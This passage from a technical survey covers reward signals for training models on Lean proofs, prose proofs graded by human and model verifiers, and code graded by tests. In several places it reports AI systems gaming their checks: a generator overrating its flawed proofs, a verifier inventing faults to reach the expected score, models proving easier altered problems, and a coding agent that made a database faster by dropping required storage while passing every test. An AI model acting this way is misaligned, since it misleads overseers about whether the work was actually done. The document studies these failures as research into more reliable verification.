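Lightman and colleagues' labellers could have marked such steps as neutral, because their labels took progress into account. Lean can't easily do the same. A list of goals shows what remains to be proved, but not how hard the goals are or whether they are provable. *Nazrin* (Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where one choice affects several goals. A prover has to supply a number x and prove that it meets two conditions, which makes three goals. Any number closes the first goal and lowers the count by one, but a bad choice can make the other two impossible to prove.

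### Finer rewards for proofs that pass

Ji and colleagues tried to measure progress and quality directly, with less success. Their model writes a proof, reads Lean's response, and revises the proof if it failed. The basic reward depends on whether the proof passes. They also tested three additions to it, each based on the tactics:

- the number of tactics in the proof
- the average "power" of the tactics, from a table that gives high values to automatic ones such as `ring`
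- how far each tactic reduces the number of goals, calculated as 1 − (goals after)/(goals before), with a minimum of zero

The starting model solved 63.1% of MiniF2F problems in 32 attempts, and training with the plain reward raised this to 68.4%. The figure was 69.2% when the reward also included the number of tactics, 68.0% when it also included power, and 67.2% when it also included the reduction in goals. Ji and colleagues judged the plain reward sufficient.

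The proof about n² + n shows a weakness of the third measure, which gives no credit for the proof's main idea, the split into cases. The split turns one goal into two, so the `obtain` line scores zero. Each `use` line replaces one goal with another and also scores zero. Only the two `ring` lines score 1.

Ji and colleagues explain the first measure by saying that fewer tactics often mean a more elegant proof, but their formula, as printed, adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour longer proofs. They don't give a margin of error for these comparisons, so a gain of 0.8 points is weak evidence in either direction.

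These results are consistent with Kim and Yun's. Ji and colleagues added the finer rewards only when a proof passed, and a passing proof has no invalid tactics, so the additions could reward only style (length, automation or a tidy list of goals). Kim and Yun distinguished between tactics only in failing proofs, which had an error to locate.

Ji and colleagues also let the same model read Lean's messages and revise its proofs. After reinforcement learning, it reached 68.4% with the messages and 65.5% without them. With a stronger starting model, the figures were 76.6% and 75.6%. The messages identify a line, a type or an unfinished goal, which gives the model far more detail than one number per tactic could.

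### How much counts as one step

Any label on a tactic depends on where one tactic ends and the next begins. Even Lean's record of a proof can divide it differently from how the proof's author did. Ji and colleagues print the record for a proof with three tactics, `intro x`, `rw [h]` and `ring`. The record has four entries because Lean lists `rw [h]`, which rewrites the goal using a known equation h, once as a whole command and again for the single rewrite inside it. Both entries list the same goals before the step and the same goals after it.

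The number of steps varies much more between proofs of the same claim. Testa's proof that n² + n is even has five tactics. rzeta0's finished proof has 13, including those inside two chains of equations that work out the algebra line by line. The search engine LeanSearch lists a theorem in Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, that n(n + 1) is even, named `Nat.even_mul_succ_self`. Someone who states the claim in that form can prove it with one tactic that cites this theorem.

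Such differences affect training. Under Kim and Yun's formula, a passing proof gets the extra tactic signal 13 times in rzeta0's version, five times in Testa's, and once in the citation. Kim and Yun also divide by the length of the proof, which partly offsets this.

Researchers can also cut existing proofs into smaller steps. *NanoProof* (2026), a paper on automated proving in Lean, describes several ways to do so. One turns a chain of equations into a separate intermediate claim for each link, plus a final tactic that combines them. Another splits a command that performs several rewrites into one command for each. If the second of two rewrites fails, the combined command gets a single fail label, while the separate commands get a pass and then a fail.

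Aniva and colleagues define a small set of "atomic" tactics, each with only a finite number of possible settings, and give an algorithm that turns any finished proof term into a series of these tactics. Ordinary tactics can have infinitely many possible settings. For instance, `use` accepts a number or formula of any length, so one `use` line can contain much of the proof.

Their algorithm also changes the order of the steps. Aniva and colleagues distinguish three views of a proof, as stored for the kernel, as presented by an author, and as found by a search. Testa's proof sets k to (m + 1)(2m + 1) before giving any reason for choosing that value. Someone looking for the proof would more likely leave k blank, expand (2m + 1)² + (2m + 1) to 4m² + 6m + 2, and halve the result. Both orders give a correct proof, but "the steps so far" are different in each.

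The kernel checks yet another version of the proof, a term built from library facts and basic rules, in which `ring` no longer appears as a command. Ji and colleagues note that one automatic tactic can replace dozens of manual steps, but the terms can be far longer than that suggests. *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025) compares the terms built by three automatic provers, each of which can be called with a single tactic. On problems that Canonical and the other prover both solved, Canonical's terms were on average 251 times shorter than Duper's and 18 times shorter than Aesop's. A label on the tactic would be a single pass however long the term was.

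Term size isn't a natural unit of reasoning either. In *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, Nikolaou (2026) wrote several versions of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes and checked them in a small kernel made for the study. One version's term had 74 parts. A second, which differed only in spelling out why a number in a list divides the list's product, had 119. A third, which proved a general lemma and then applied it, had 94. When Nikolaou simplified the first and third terms as far as the rules allowed, they became identical.

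Lean's logic takes this to an extreme by treating any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a principle called *proof irrelevance*. Nikolaou points out that Euclid's proof and a topological one are therefore the same by Lean's own notion of equality. The kernel still checks each term in full, but anything that later relies on the theorem depends only on some proof having passed.

Dividing a proof into steps differently changes the number of labels and where the first error falls, but a correct proof still passes. A developer who uses tactic labels has to choose a division, and two developers with the same proofs and the same version of Lean could reasonably choose differently.

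### The right proof of the wrong statement

A passing check shows that the statement in the file has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone meant to prove. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes this distinction for Lean.

Suppose the claim about n² + n asked for a rational number k, instead of a natural number, with n² + n = 2k. A model could choose k = (n² + n)/2 and finish with `ring`. Every tactic would be valid and the proof would pass, but the theorem wouldn't show that n² + n is even, because every rational number equals 2k for some rational k. Labels on the tactics wouldn't reveal the mistake, which is in the theorem statement.

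The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a similar example with Fermat's Last Theorem in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. Buzzard writes it in Lean for all natural numbers a, b and c. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because a, b and c can all be 0. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would be noticed as soon as someone tried. The version of the n² + n claim with a rational k is more dangerous because it is true and easy to prove.

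Buzzard also examined a large collection of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers that impressive in itself, but checking the corollary doesn't check the proof of the conjecture.

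OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formal versions were still incomplete. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet checked systematically that the Lean statements matched the written ones, although Buzzard saw no reason to expect mismatches.

An expert can quickly compare a two-line statement with the original, but some statements depend on far more text. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib didn't yet contain. The company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depended on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, including those of all 26 exceptional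 "sporadic" groups, most of which Mathlib lacked. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

According to the Xena post, by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that the system proved it. This is reasonable for mistakes that would make the theorem false. If a wrong definition left one of the sporadic groups off the list, for example, a proof should be impossible. The argument is weaker for a definition that is too broad, because a list with extra entries could still include every finite simple group. The theorem would then be true but less informative than the real one.

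Some tools make a pass more trustworthy. The Lean manual sorts proofs into honest attempts, which may contain accidental mistakes, and malicious ones, which may be meant to mislead. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the second group. For these it recommends `comparator`, a program that checks a submission against a trusted copy of the statement. This prevents a model from proving an easier statement instead, but a person still has to make sure the trusted copy is right. Checkers can also have bugs, and Buzzard mentions one in Lean that affected soundness, the guarantee that Lean accepts only valid proofs.

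How much a pass covers also depends on who wrote the formal statement. If a developer supplies it, the model's declared output is the proof alone, and Lean checks all of it. If someone asks a question in English and the model writes both the statement and the proof, the declared output includes both, and Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement. A complete outcome label would also need a person or model that can read English and Lean to judge whether the statement correctly translates the question.

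Translation errors can enter training in the same way. Ji and colleagues used a model to translate mathematics problems into Lean, then kept the statements that their prover could prove in between one and four out of eight attempts. This removes false statements, such as Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem, because they can't be proved, but it doesn't remove mistranslations that are true and moderately difficult. These do little harm if the aim is to teach a model to prove whatever formal statement it receives, since the proofs are still valid. They become harmful if someone later mistakes a proof of the mistranslated statement for an answer to the original problem.

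## Proofs in prose, graded by people and models

A proof in ordinary prose avoids the problem of translating a claim into Lean, but no kernel can check it. A person or a language model has to read the argument and decide whether it works. Checking only the conclusion isn't enough, because a failed proof that n² + n is always even can end with the same statement as a correct one. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) treat a proof as correct if each step follows from the ones before it, so even a single overall grade depends on reading the steps.

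### From the steps to a mark

Suppose a model hands in this proof:

1. If n is even, then n = 2m for some whole number m, so n² + n = 4m² + 2m = 2(2m² + m), which is even.
2. If n is odd, then n = 2m + 1 for some whole number m, so n² + n = 4m² + 6m + 2.
3. This equals 2(2m² + 3m + 2), which is even.
4. Every whole number is even or odd, so n² + n is always even.

In DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues score a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound overall but it has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a severe gap. A grader using this scale would find that step 3 is false, because the last term in the brackets should be 1, not 2. The proof needs only that the expression is twice a whole number, which is still true after the correction, so the grader would give it 0.5.

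The earlier flawed argument, which assumed that n² and n are even for every n, also has one invalid step. But that step leaves out every odd number, so most graders would probably give the argument 0. Labeling each step valid or invalid isn't enough to explain the difference between the two marks. The grader also has to judge how much damage each error does, so the overall mark here contains information that the step labels lack.

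### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade and to prove

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the Art of Problem Solving website, had a model write and repeatedly revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample of them. They used these scores to train a verifier, a model that reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults, and gives a score s′. If the expert's score was s, the verifier's reward was

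R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the response includes the required parts and 0 otherwise. For the proof with the algebra slip, a verifier that answers 0.5 earns the full reward, and one that answers 0 or 1 earns half.

The verifier then supplied the reward for a generator, the model that writes the proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the assessment too:

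R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta)

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and R_meta, from 0 to 1, rates the quality of the generator's written self-assessment. With R_meta at its maximum, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
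| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that can't solve a problem does better by reporting the failure, and better still by finding and fixing the fault before submitting the proof.

The generator receives process or outcome supervision depending on the definition, and the four classifications are the same as for the training run with Lean. It is process supervision if the line depends on what the checker grades or on whether the reward comes only after consequences, and outcome supervision if the line depends on how finely the checker grades or on how developers build the system. When the proof is the declared output, the verifier's score for it is an outcome label.

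Unlike Lean, a prose verifier can be fooled by good writing. Training reinforces whatever gets a high score, including a confident sentence that hides a gap in the proof.

Some other researchers describe this kind of grading as outcome-based, and others as process-based. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write olympiad proofs. Another model marked each proof out of 7, using a marking scheme for that problem. In one scheme, a proof earns 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it repeats. Qu, Setlur and colleagues call this "outcome-reward RL" and say they use no process rewards, although most of the marks are for intermediate results. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe grading whole proofs as process verification.

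### The same gap in the grader's own work

The verifier's response also has a result (the score) and some working (the analysis that leads to it). The original reward depended only on the score and the format, so Shao and colleagues noticed that the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof while inventing the faults. Given the argument that n² and n are always even, it might wrongly object that two even numbers needn't have an even sum, and then correctly score the proof 0. The verifier would then be in the same position as the solver whose flawed solution ended in "Yes".

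Their remedy was a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts rated the verifier's analyses by whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict these ratings, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating:

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

On held-out proofs, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. A developer who measured only score accuracy would have seen no change. The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain because the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the final ratings, so the verifier may partly have learned what the meta-verifier rates highly.

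The meta-verifier also writes an analysis, but its training rewarded only the format and the rating, so it could in principle give the right rating for bad reasons. Shao and colleagues added no further level of checking, arguing that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one.

Kong and colleagues measured the same gap in other models. They collected 888 model-written proofs in undergraduate and doctoral-level mathematics, and experts marked the errors in each. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the experts'. Across 11 models and settings, the average drop was 12.3 percentage points.

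They also trained one 35-billion-parameter verifier on verdicts alone and another on both verdicts and reasons. The starting model scored 61.5 on a measure that balances performance on valid and invalid proofs. Training on verdicts alone raised the score to 66.4, and training on both raised it to 69.0. So rewarding good reasons may improve the verdicts too, though the test had only 94 proofs. The gain from verdicts alone fits the earlier results for TIPS, in which outcome rewards improved step-checking.

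### When "every step is valid" is the wrong test

Prose proofs leave out some details. Step 2 of the proof above doesn't show the expansion of (2m + 1)², and few graders would mind. An olympiad marker would accept "n² is odd when n is odd" without proof, but a teacher of a first course on proofs might object. Under Shao and colleagues' instructions, a proof that relies on a result from a paper can't score 1 unless it also proves that result, a requirement that much published mathematics would fail.

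Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran into the problem when they used Lean to label prose. They had a model write each sentence of a proof together with a matching step in Lean, without feedback from Lean. If the Lean step failed, a second model decided whether the mathematics or only the formal version was at fault. In a blind check, another model judged between 23 and 28 of every 30 steps in the formal-fault categories to be sound, so the researchers discarded proofs that first failed in this way. But the checking model also judged 13 of 30 steps labelled as unjustified assumptions to be correct and justified.

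The remaining labels also follow a convention. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues can mark a true step as incorrect if its justification is inadequate, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one small verifier on their own labels and another on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues. The first did better on four of five benchmarks but 8.1 points worse on ProcessBench. The different conventions may explain part of that gap, although ProcessBench's short solutions also resemble the second verifier's training data.

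Model graders can be too strict or too generous about gaps. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, often about conventional omissions or harmless notation. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* reports that its strict step-by-step prompt made models reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect proofs) by 27.3%. This may be because a grader who checks one step at a time misses how the larger argument resolves an apparent problem. The opposite failure is silent repair, in which the grader thinks of the missing argument and passes the proof as if the writer had supplied it. One prompt in that paper makes use of this habit by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

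Labeling the first error can also mislead when that error is repairable. Kong and colleagues found that model-written proofs often contain minor slips before the mistake that invalidates them, so their experts read each proof to the end and recorded recoverable errors separately from the first fatal one. If the proof about n² + n had an arithmetic slip in the even case and omitted the odd case, the first-error label would fall on the slip, even though the proof fails because of the missing case, which has no line to label.

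A proof can also deserve a 0 even if every step is valid. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for attempting open problems, reports that models sometimes changed the problem slightly and then proved the new version. They might strengthen an assumption or prove only a special case. This is the prose equivalent of a Lean proof of the wrong statement, and the grader can catch it only by comparing the proof with the original problem.

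Suppose a marking scheme for the n² + n problem gives partial credit, with 2 points for splitting it into cases, 2 for the even case and 3 for the odd one. A proof of the even case alone might get 2 out of 7. A mark from 0 to 7 can carry up to three bits of information, compared with one for a pass or fail. But it measures how much the writer achieved, so two proofs with 4 points may have gone wrong in different places.

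Graders can't always score each item of a proof separately and add up the points. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, built test cases by inserting errors into correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad to match chosen marks. They penalised errors in foundational parts of a proof more heavily, because a gap there usually means losing points on later items too. Schemes like those of Qu and colleagues handle some of these cases with explicit caps, such as a maximum of 5 out of 7 for a proof with a particular gap.

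### How closely graders agree

Several groups have had two or more people grade the same proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs graded by 13 judges, with about a tenth of the proofs graded twice. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) covers competition problems, and *IMProofBench* (2025) covers research-level ones.

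| Source | What people graded more than once | Scale | Same grade | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | About 500 proofs | Correct or incorrect | 90.4% | – |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 48 proofs | 0 to 7 | 58% | 85% |
| *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* | 41% of its solutions | 0 to 7 | – | 87.5% |
| *IMProofBench* | 43 questions, 144 comparisons | 0 to 3 | 56.2% | 89.6% |

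The finer scales produce fewer exact matches, and agreement within one point is much easier to reach on a scale from 0 to 3 than on one from 0 to 7. If judges make mistakes independently, Dekoninck and colleagues' figure implies that each is wrong about 5% of the time. They gave their judges detailed rules about acceptable omissions, and most of the remaining disagreements came from errors that one judge missed.

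In *IMProofBench*, graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. Some of the disagreement arose because one grader didn't know that a theorem cited by the model existed. The graders made yes-or-no judgements about whole answers and didn't label steps, but their disagreement suggests that step labels for advanced proofs would depend on the kind of judgement that experts find harder to agree on.

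A benchmark usually stores one grade per proof, which hides any disagreement between graders. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled their disputes. The experts judged each proof's logic, not its resemblance to a reference solution, so an unexpected method could earn full marks.

Model graders come close to people on some of these collections. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 90.8% of proofs in Dekoninck and colleagues' test, about as often as two judges agreed with each other. On Ospanov and colleagues' 48 proofs, though, the two annotators agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models agreed with the reference marks. Averages can also look better than individual grades because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* reports that its automatic grader's average marks for 14 models correlated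 with human averages at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. The researchers still recommend human checks on individual grades, which have to be right if they are used as a training reward.

### Newer graders and the cost of unanimity

DeepSeekMath-V2 moved away from human grading. In its last two rounds of training, a proof scored 1 if the verifier, over repeated attempts, found no fault that the meta-verifier confirmed. In spot checks, these scores agreed well with experts' judgments. But a 1 now meant only that the models had not found and confirmed a fault, which is weaker than a pass from Lean.

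Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, adapted this approach for NVIDIA's Nemotron models. They set the weight on self-assessment to zero, so the generator's reward depended only on the score for its proof. They stopped searching once a proof had been judged perfect all 16 times, eight times by each of two differently trained versions of the model.

Suppose each judgement had an independent 30% chance of catching a fatal flaw. All 16 would miss it only about 0.3% of the time. But if each also had a 5% chance of objecting to a correct proof, the panel would reject 56% of correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues found a similar trade-off on 300 proofs, using the marks of three other AI models as the reference:

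| Perfect judgements required | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

They chose unanimity because accepting a bad proof ends the search, while rejecting a good one only delays it. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports a similar pattern with cheaper models, with unanimous panels accepting fewer incorrect proofs and majority votes recognising more of the correct ones. Kong and colleagues also require unanimity, across eight passes of a verifier trained on about 2,000 expert annotations.

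Other systems differ in what they ask the grader to produce. Ospanov and colleagues have a model argue for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then rate how fair each case is, with more ratings for the marks that look most promising. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues train their verifier on step labels as well as a verdict. For a proof that contains an error, its reward is

r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × v

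where R_c is the share of correct steps it labels correct, R_i is the share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect, and v is 1 if its overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. They use the first-error rule, so steps 3 and 4 of the proof with the algebra slip would both count as wrong. A verifier that flagged only step 3 would have R_c = 1, R_i = 0.5 and v = 1, for a reward of 0.65. Here the grader itself receives process supervision in the sense of separate labels on steps, although those labels apply to the proof and not to the grader's own reasoning.

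The labels came from 10,634 proofs and required no human annotation. After training, the verifier labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 held-out proofs, compared with 60.3% for a verifier trained on human labels. The practical gain was smaller when it chose among 16 olympiad proofs, where 35.9% of its choices were correct, compared with 32.4% for random selection. The researchers didn't test labels from a model on the same proofs, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from Lean.

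More judgements help less when the judges share a weakness. In Moshkov and colleagues' test, one proof that passed all 16 judgements had an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. A third version of the model judged the proof eight more times and gave it a perfect score each time. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, their system's internal scores and a separate panel of AI models both put its total at about 32 points out of 42. The official human graders gave it 30, still enough for gold. The whole difference came from two problems, on which the human graders gave one point each.

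## Programs graded by tests

A reader can inspect the lines of a program, like those of a proof, but tests check only the results the program returns for chosen inputs. A program can therefore pass all its tests even if one of its lines is wrong for almost every input.

### Three programs and their verdicts

Suppose the task is to return (n² + n)/2 for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. One program uses the formula:

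`return n * (n + 1) // 2`

Another looks up the answer in a list:

`return [1, 3, 6, 10, 15][n - 1]`

A third starts with a total of 1 and adds the numbers from 2 to n:

```
total = 1
for i in range(2, n + 1):
    total = total + i
return total
```

| Program | Tests at n = 1 to 5 | Tests at n = 0 to 5 | Tests at n = 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 11 of 11 |
| Lookup table | 5 of 5 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 11 |
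| Loop | 5 of 5 | 5 of 6 | 10 of 11 |

The lookup table has no entry for n = 6 or above, so Python stops with an error. At n = 0 the table returns 15, because Python treats position −1 as the last item in a list. The loop returns 1 instead of 0 at n = 0 and is right everywhere else.

If the tests cover only n = 1 to 5, all three programs pass. For the formula and the lookup table, a pass shows that their one line gives the right number for those five inputs. The formula is right for every n and the lookup table for no n beyond 5, but the tests give both the same result.

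The loop fails an added test at n = 0, so something is wrong with it. A programmer could start the total at 0 and the loop at 1, which changes the first two lines, or change only the last line to return 0 when n is 0. Both repairs work, so the tests don't determine which line contained the mistake.

This difficulty doesn't arise in the same way for proofs, because a line of a proof makes a claim, such as "n² is even", that is true or false. A line of code gives an instruction, and `total = 1` is neither true nor false until somebody says what the total should be at that point. Mistakes in code can also cancel out. The result of the flawed program `n * n // 2 + n // 2` is one too low for every odd n, and adding `n % 2`, the remainder when n is divided by 2, makes it right for every n, even though both of the original halvings remain. *BoostAPR* (2026), a work on automatic program repair, says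 that the "steps" used for step-by-step feedback in mathematics do not map naturally to code edits.

### How much a pass covers

How often a wrong program passes depends on the tests. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, argued that checking intermediate steps matters less for code than for mathematics, because coding problems usually come with several tests and wrong code is unlikely to pass them all. This argument is weaker when there are few tests. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises, has three per problem. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, altered lines in MBPP's reference solutions and found that some programs with errors still passed, so they had a language model write more tests.

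*RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures of a test suite. *Line coverage* is the percentage of executable lines that run during the tests. The *mutation score* is the percentage of slightly changed versions of the program that fail at least one test. A single test at n = 0 gives the formula program 100% line coverage. But if `n + 1` is changed to `n - 1`, the program still returns 0 there, so the test misses the change. A test at n = 3 would catch it, because the changed program returns 3 instead of 6.

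Line coverage shows that a line ran but not that it is correct, so the lookup table also gets 100%. Bruches and colleagues cite a large study at Meta in which many of the tests that engineers accepted added no line coverage but substantially improved the mutation score. Low coverage is still informative, because passing tests give no evidence about lines that never ran.

### Three declared outputs for one task

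How much of the result the tests cover also depends on what the task counts as the result. If the result is only the numbers that the program returns at the test inputs, a suite that checks all of these numbers checks the entire output, and the lookup table is as good as the formula. That would suit somebody who needs only those five values and will throw the program away.

The declared output is usually the source text, because the user wants to run the program on other inputs. The test verdict is still an outcome label by the formal definition, since two identical programs get the same verdict if they behave the same way each time they run. But the tests check only a small part of what the program can do. A reviewer could instead read the source and give one verdict on all of it, much as a grader does with a proof in prose.

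The declared output could also include a proof that the program meets its specification. If f(n) is the number that the program returns, a suitable specification is:

for every n = 0, 1, 2, …, 2 × f(n) = n² + n

A proof that the formula meets this has to show that halving n(n + 1) never discards a remainder, so checking the program includes proving the original claim that n² + n is always even. The lookup table and the loop can't be proved to meet it, because the table fails at n = 6 and the loop fails at n = 0.

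Only this third arrangement approaches the formal-proof case, because a proof assistant can check every inference and the conclusion applies to every input. But which programs pass depends on the specification. If the specification covered only n from 1 to 5, the lookup table could also be proved correct, and if it began at n = 1, so could the loop. The specification also leaves out speed. At n = 1,000,000,000, a corrected loop would do about a billion additions, while the formula does one.

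A valid proof also does not label individual lines of the program as correct or flawed, because the proof assistant checks only the steps of the proof. The version with two flawed halvings and a correction meets the specification, so it could be proved correct.

### Verified programs in practice

Developers now apply this method to much larger software. Lorica (2026) describes lean-zip, a data compression program written in Lean, in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*. Its proof establishes that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the exact original, at any compression setting. AI agents repeatedly changed the program to make it faster, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, while a program written in Rust took 5.77 seconds. Other highly optimised libraries were faster,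 and lean-zip used more memory.

The project needs both the proof and the benchmark because they check different things. A program that returned its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy the round-trip property without compressing anything.

Lorica also recounts how a coding agent made a database six times faster by having it no longer store data as required. The modified database passed every test. A proof would have caught this only if the specification required storage, which is easy to forget because it seems too obvious to write down.

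When the deployed program isn't written in Lean, it may also differ from the version that Lean checks. Microsoft researchers are verifying parts of SymCrypt, the company's cryptographic library, with Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust into a form Lean can analyse. AI helps with the proofs, while experts remain responsible for important specifications and assumptions. Lorica warns that assumptions about the environment where software runs can also be wrong.

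### Does partial credit help?

Most training on code still relies on tests. The simplest reward is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. On hard problems, all of a model's attempts may get 0, and comparing them then provides no training signal. An obvious remedy is to reward the share of tests passed. Each test checks the whole program's behaviour on one input, so this reward splits the outcome into parts rather than labelling steps.

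Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, keeping everything else the same. They trained three models, one of them with two algorithms, for 768 updates each. The figures below are the percentages of held-out problems solved in one attempt, or in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Model and algorithm | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, share passed | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, share passed |
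|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit did not reliably beat the all-or-nothing reward. In the first row, partial credit led early in training, but its lead shrank to 0.3 points by the end. With 16 attempts, the all-or-nothing reward did better in all four comparisons. Giving more weight to harder tests didn't help, and neither did switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing after 256 updates.

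The tests did produce many intermediate scores, so Li and colleagues examined what the model learned from them. They took 392 problems on which none of the model's 16 attempts had passed, and obtained a correct solution to each from a stronger model. They then made one small training update using the intermediate scores and found that, on the whole, it barely changed the likelihood of the model producing the correct solution.

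For example, with tests at n = 0 to 5, the lookup table passes five of six. The program with the two flawed halvings passes only three, although adding one term would fix it. If these are the only two attempts, the average score is 4/6, so the lookup table scores 1/6 above average and the other program 1/6 below. Training therefore makes the lookup table more likely. An all-or-nothing reward would give both programs 0, so training would not change how likely either one is.

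Li and colleagues had a language model separate the failed attempts that a small patch could fix from those with an unsuitable approach, such as a different core algorithm or one that was too slow. In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), an attempt with an unsuitable approach scored above average while a nearly correct one scored below average. One brute-force program passed 84% of its tests before larger inputs made it run out of time.

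*Beyond Binary* (2026) is more hopeful. It attributes part of the problem to the number of easy tests. If a suite has nine easy tests and one hard one, a model can gain far more by passing the easy ones. Its method, VeRPO, corrects for this by adjusting the tests' weights during training, and adds a reward based on the whole suite. Li and colleagues' weighted version also favoured harder tests, but it used a different scheme, so their result doesn't rule out VeRPO. They also tested only models of 4 to 7 billion parameters and algorithms that compare a group of attempts without a separate model to estimate their value.

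### Rewards for compiling, running and tidy code

Developers can also give credit for getting partway to a test. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses these rewards, where k is the number of tests passed and T is the total:

| Stage the program reaches | Reward |
|---|---|
| Doesn't parse as Python | 0 |
| Parses | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

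These are stages in checking a finished program, and each judges the whole program, so they too split the outcome. A program that always prints 7 would get 0.6 on the running example without getting any answer right. The lookup table, adapted to print its result, would get about 0.93 with tests at 0 to 5.

Other rewards don't require running the code. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on diffusion language models, which refine a whole program over multiple passes instead of writing it from left to right. One reward came from Pylint, which checks code for issues such as undefined names, unreachable code and unused variables. The figures are for the model DiffuCoder, and a problem counts as solved only if all three attempts pass.

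| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Code can be extracted from the response | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| Code parses | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| Similarity to a reference solution | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |

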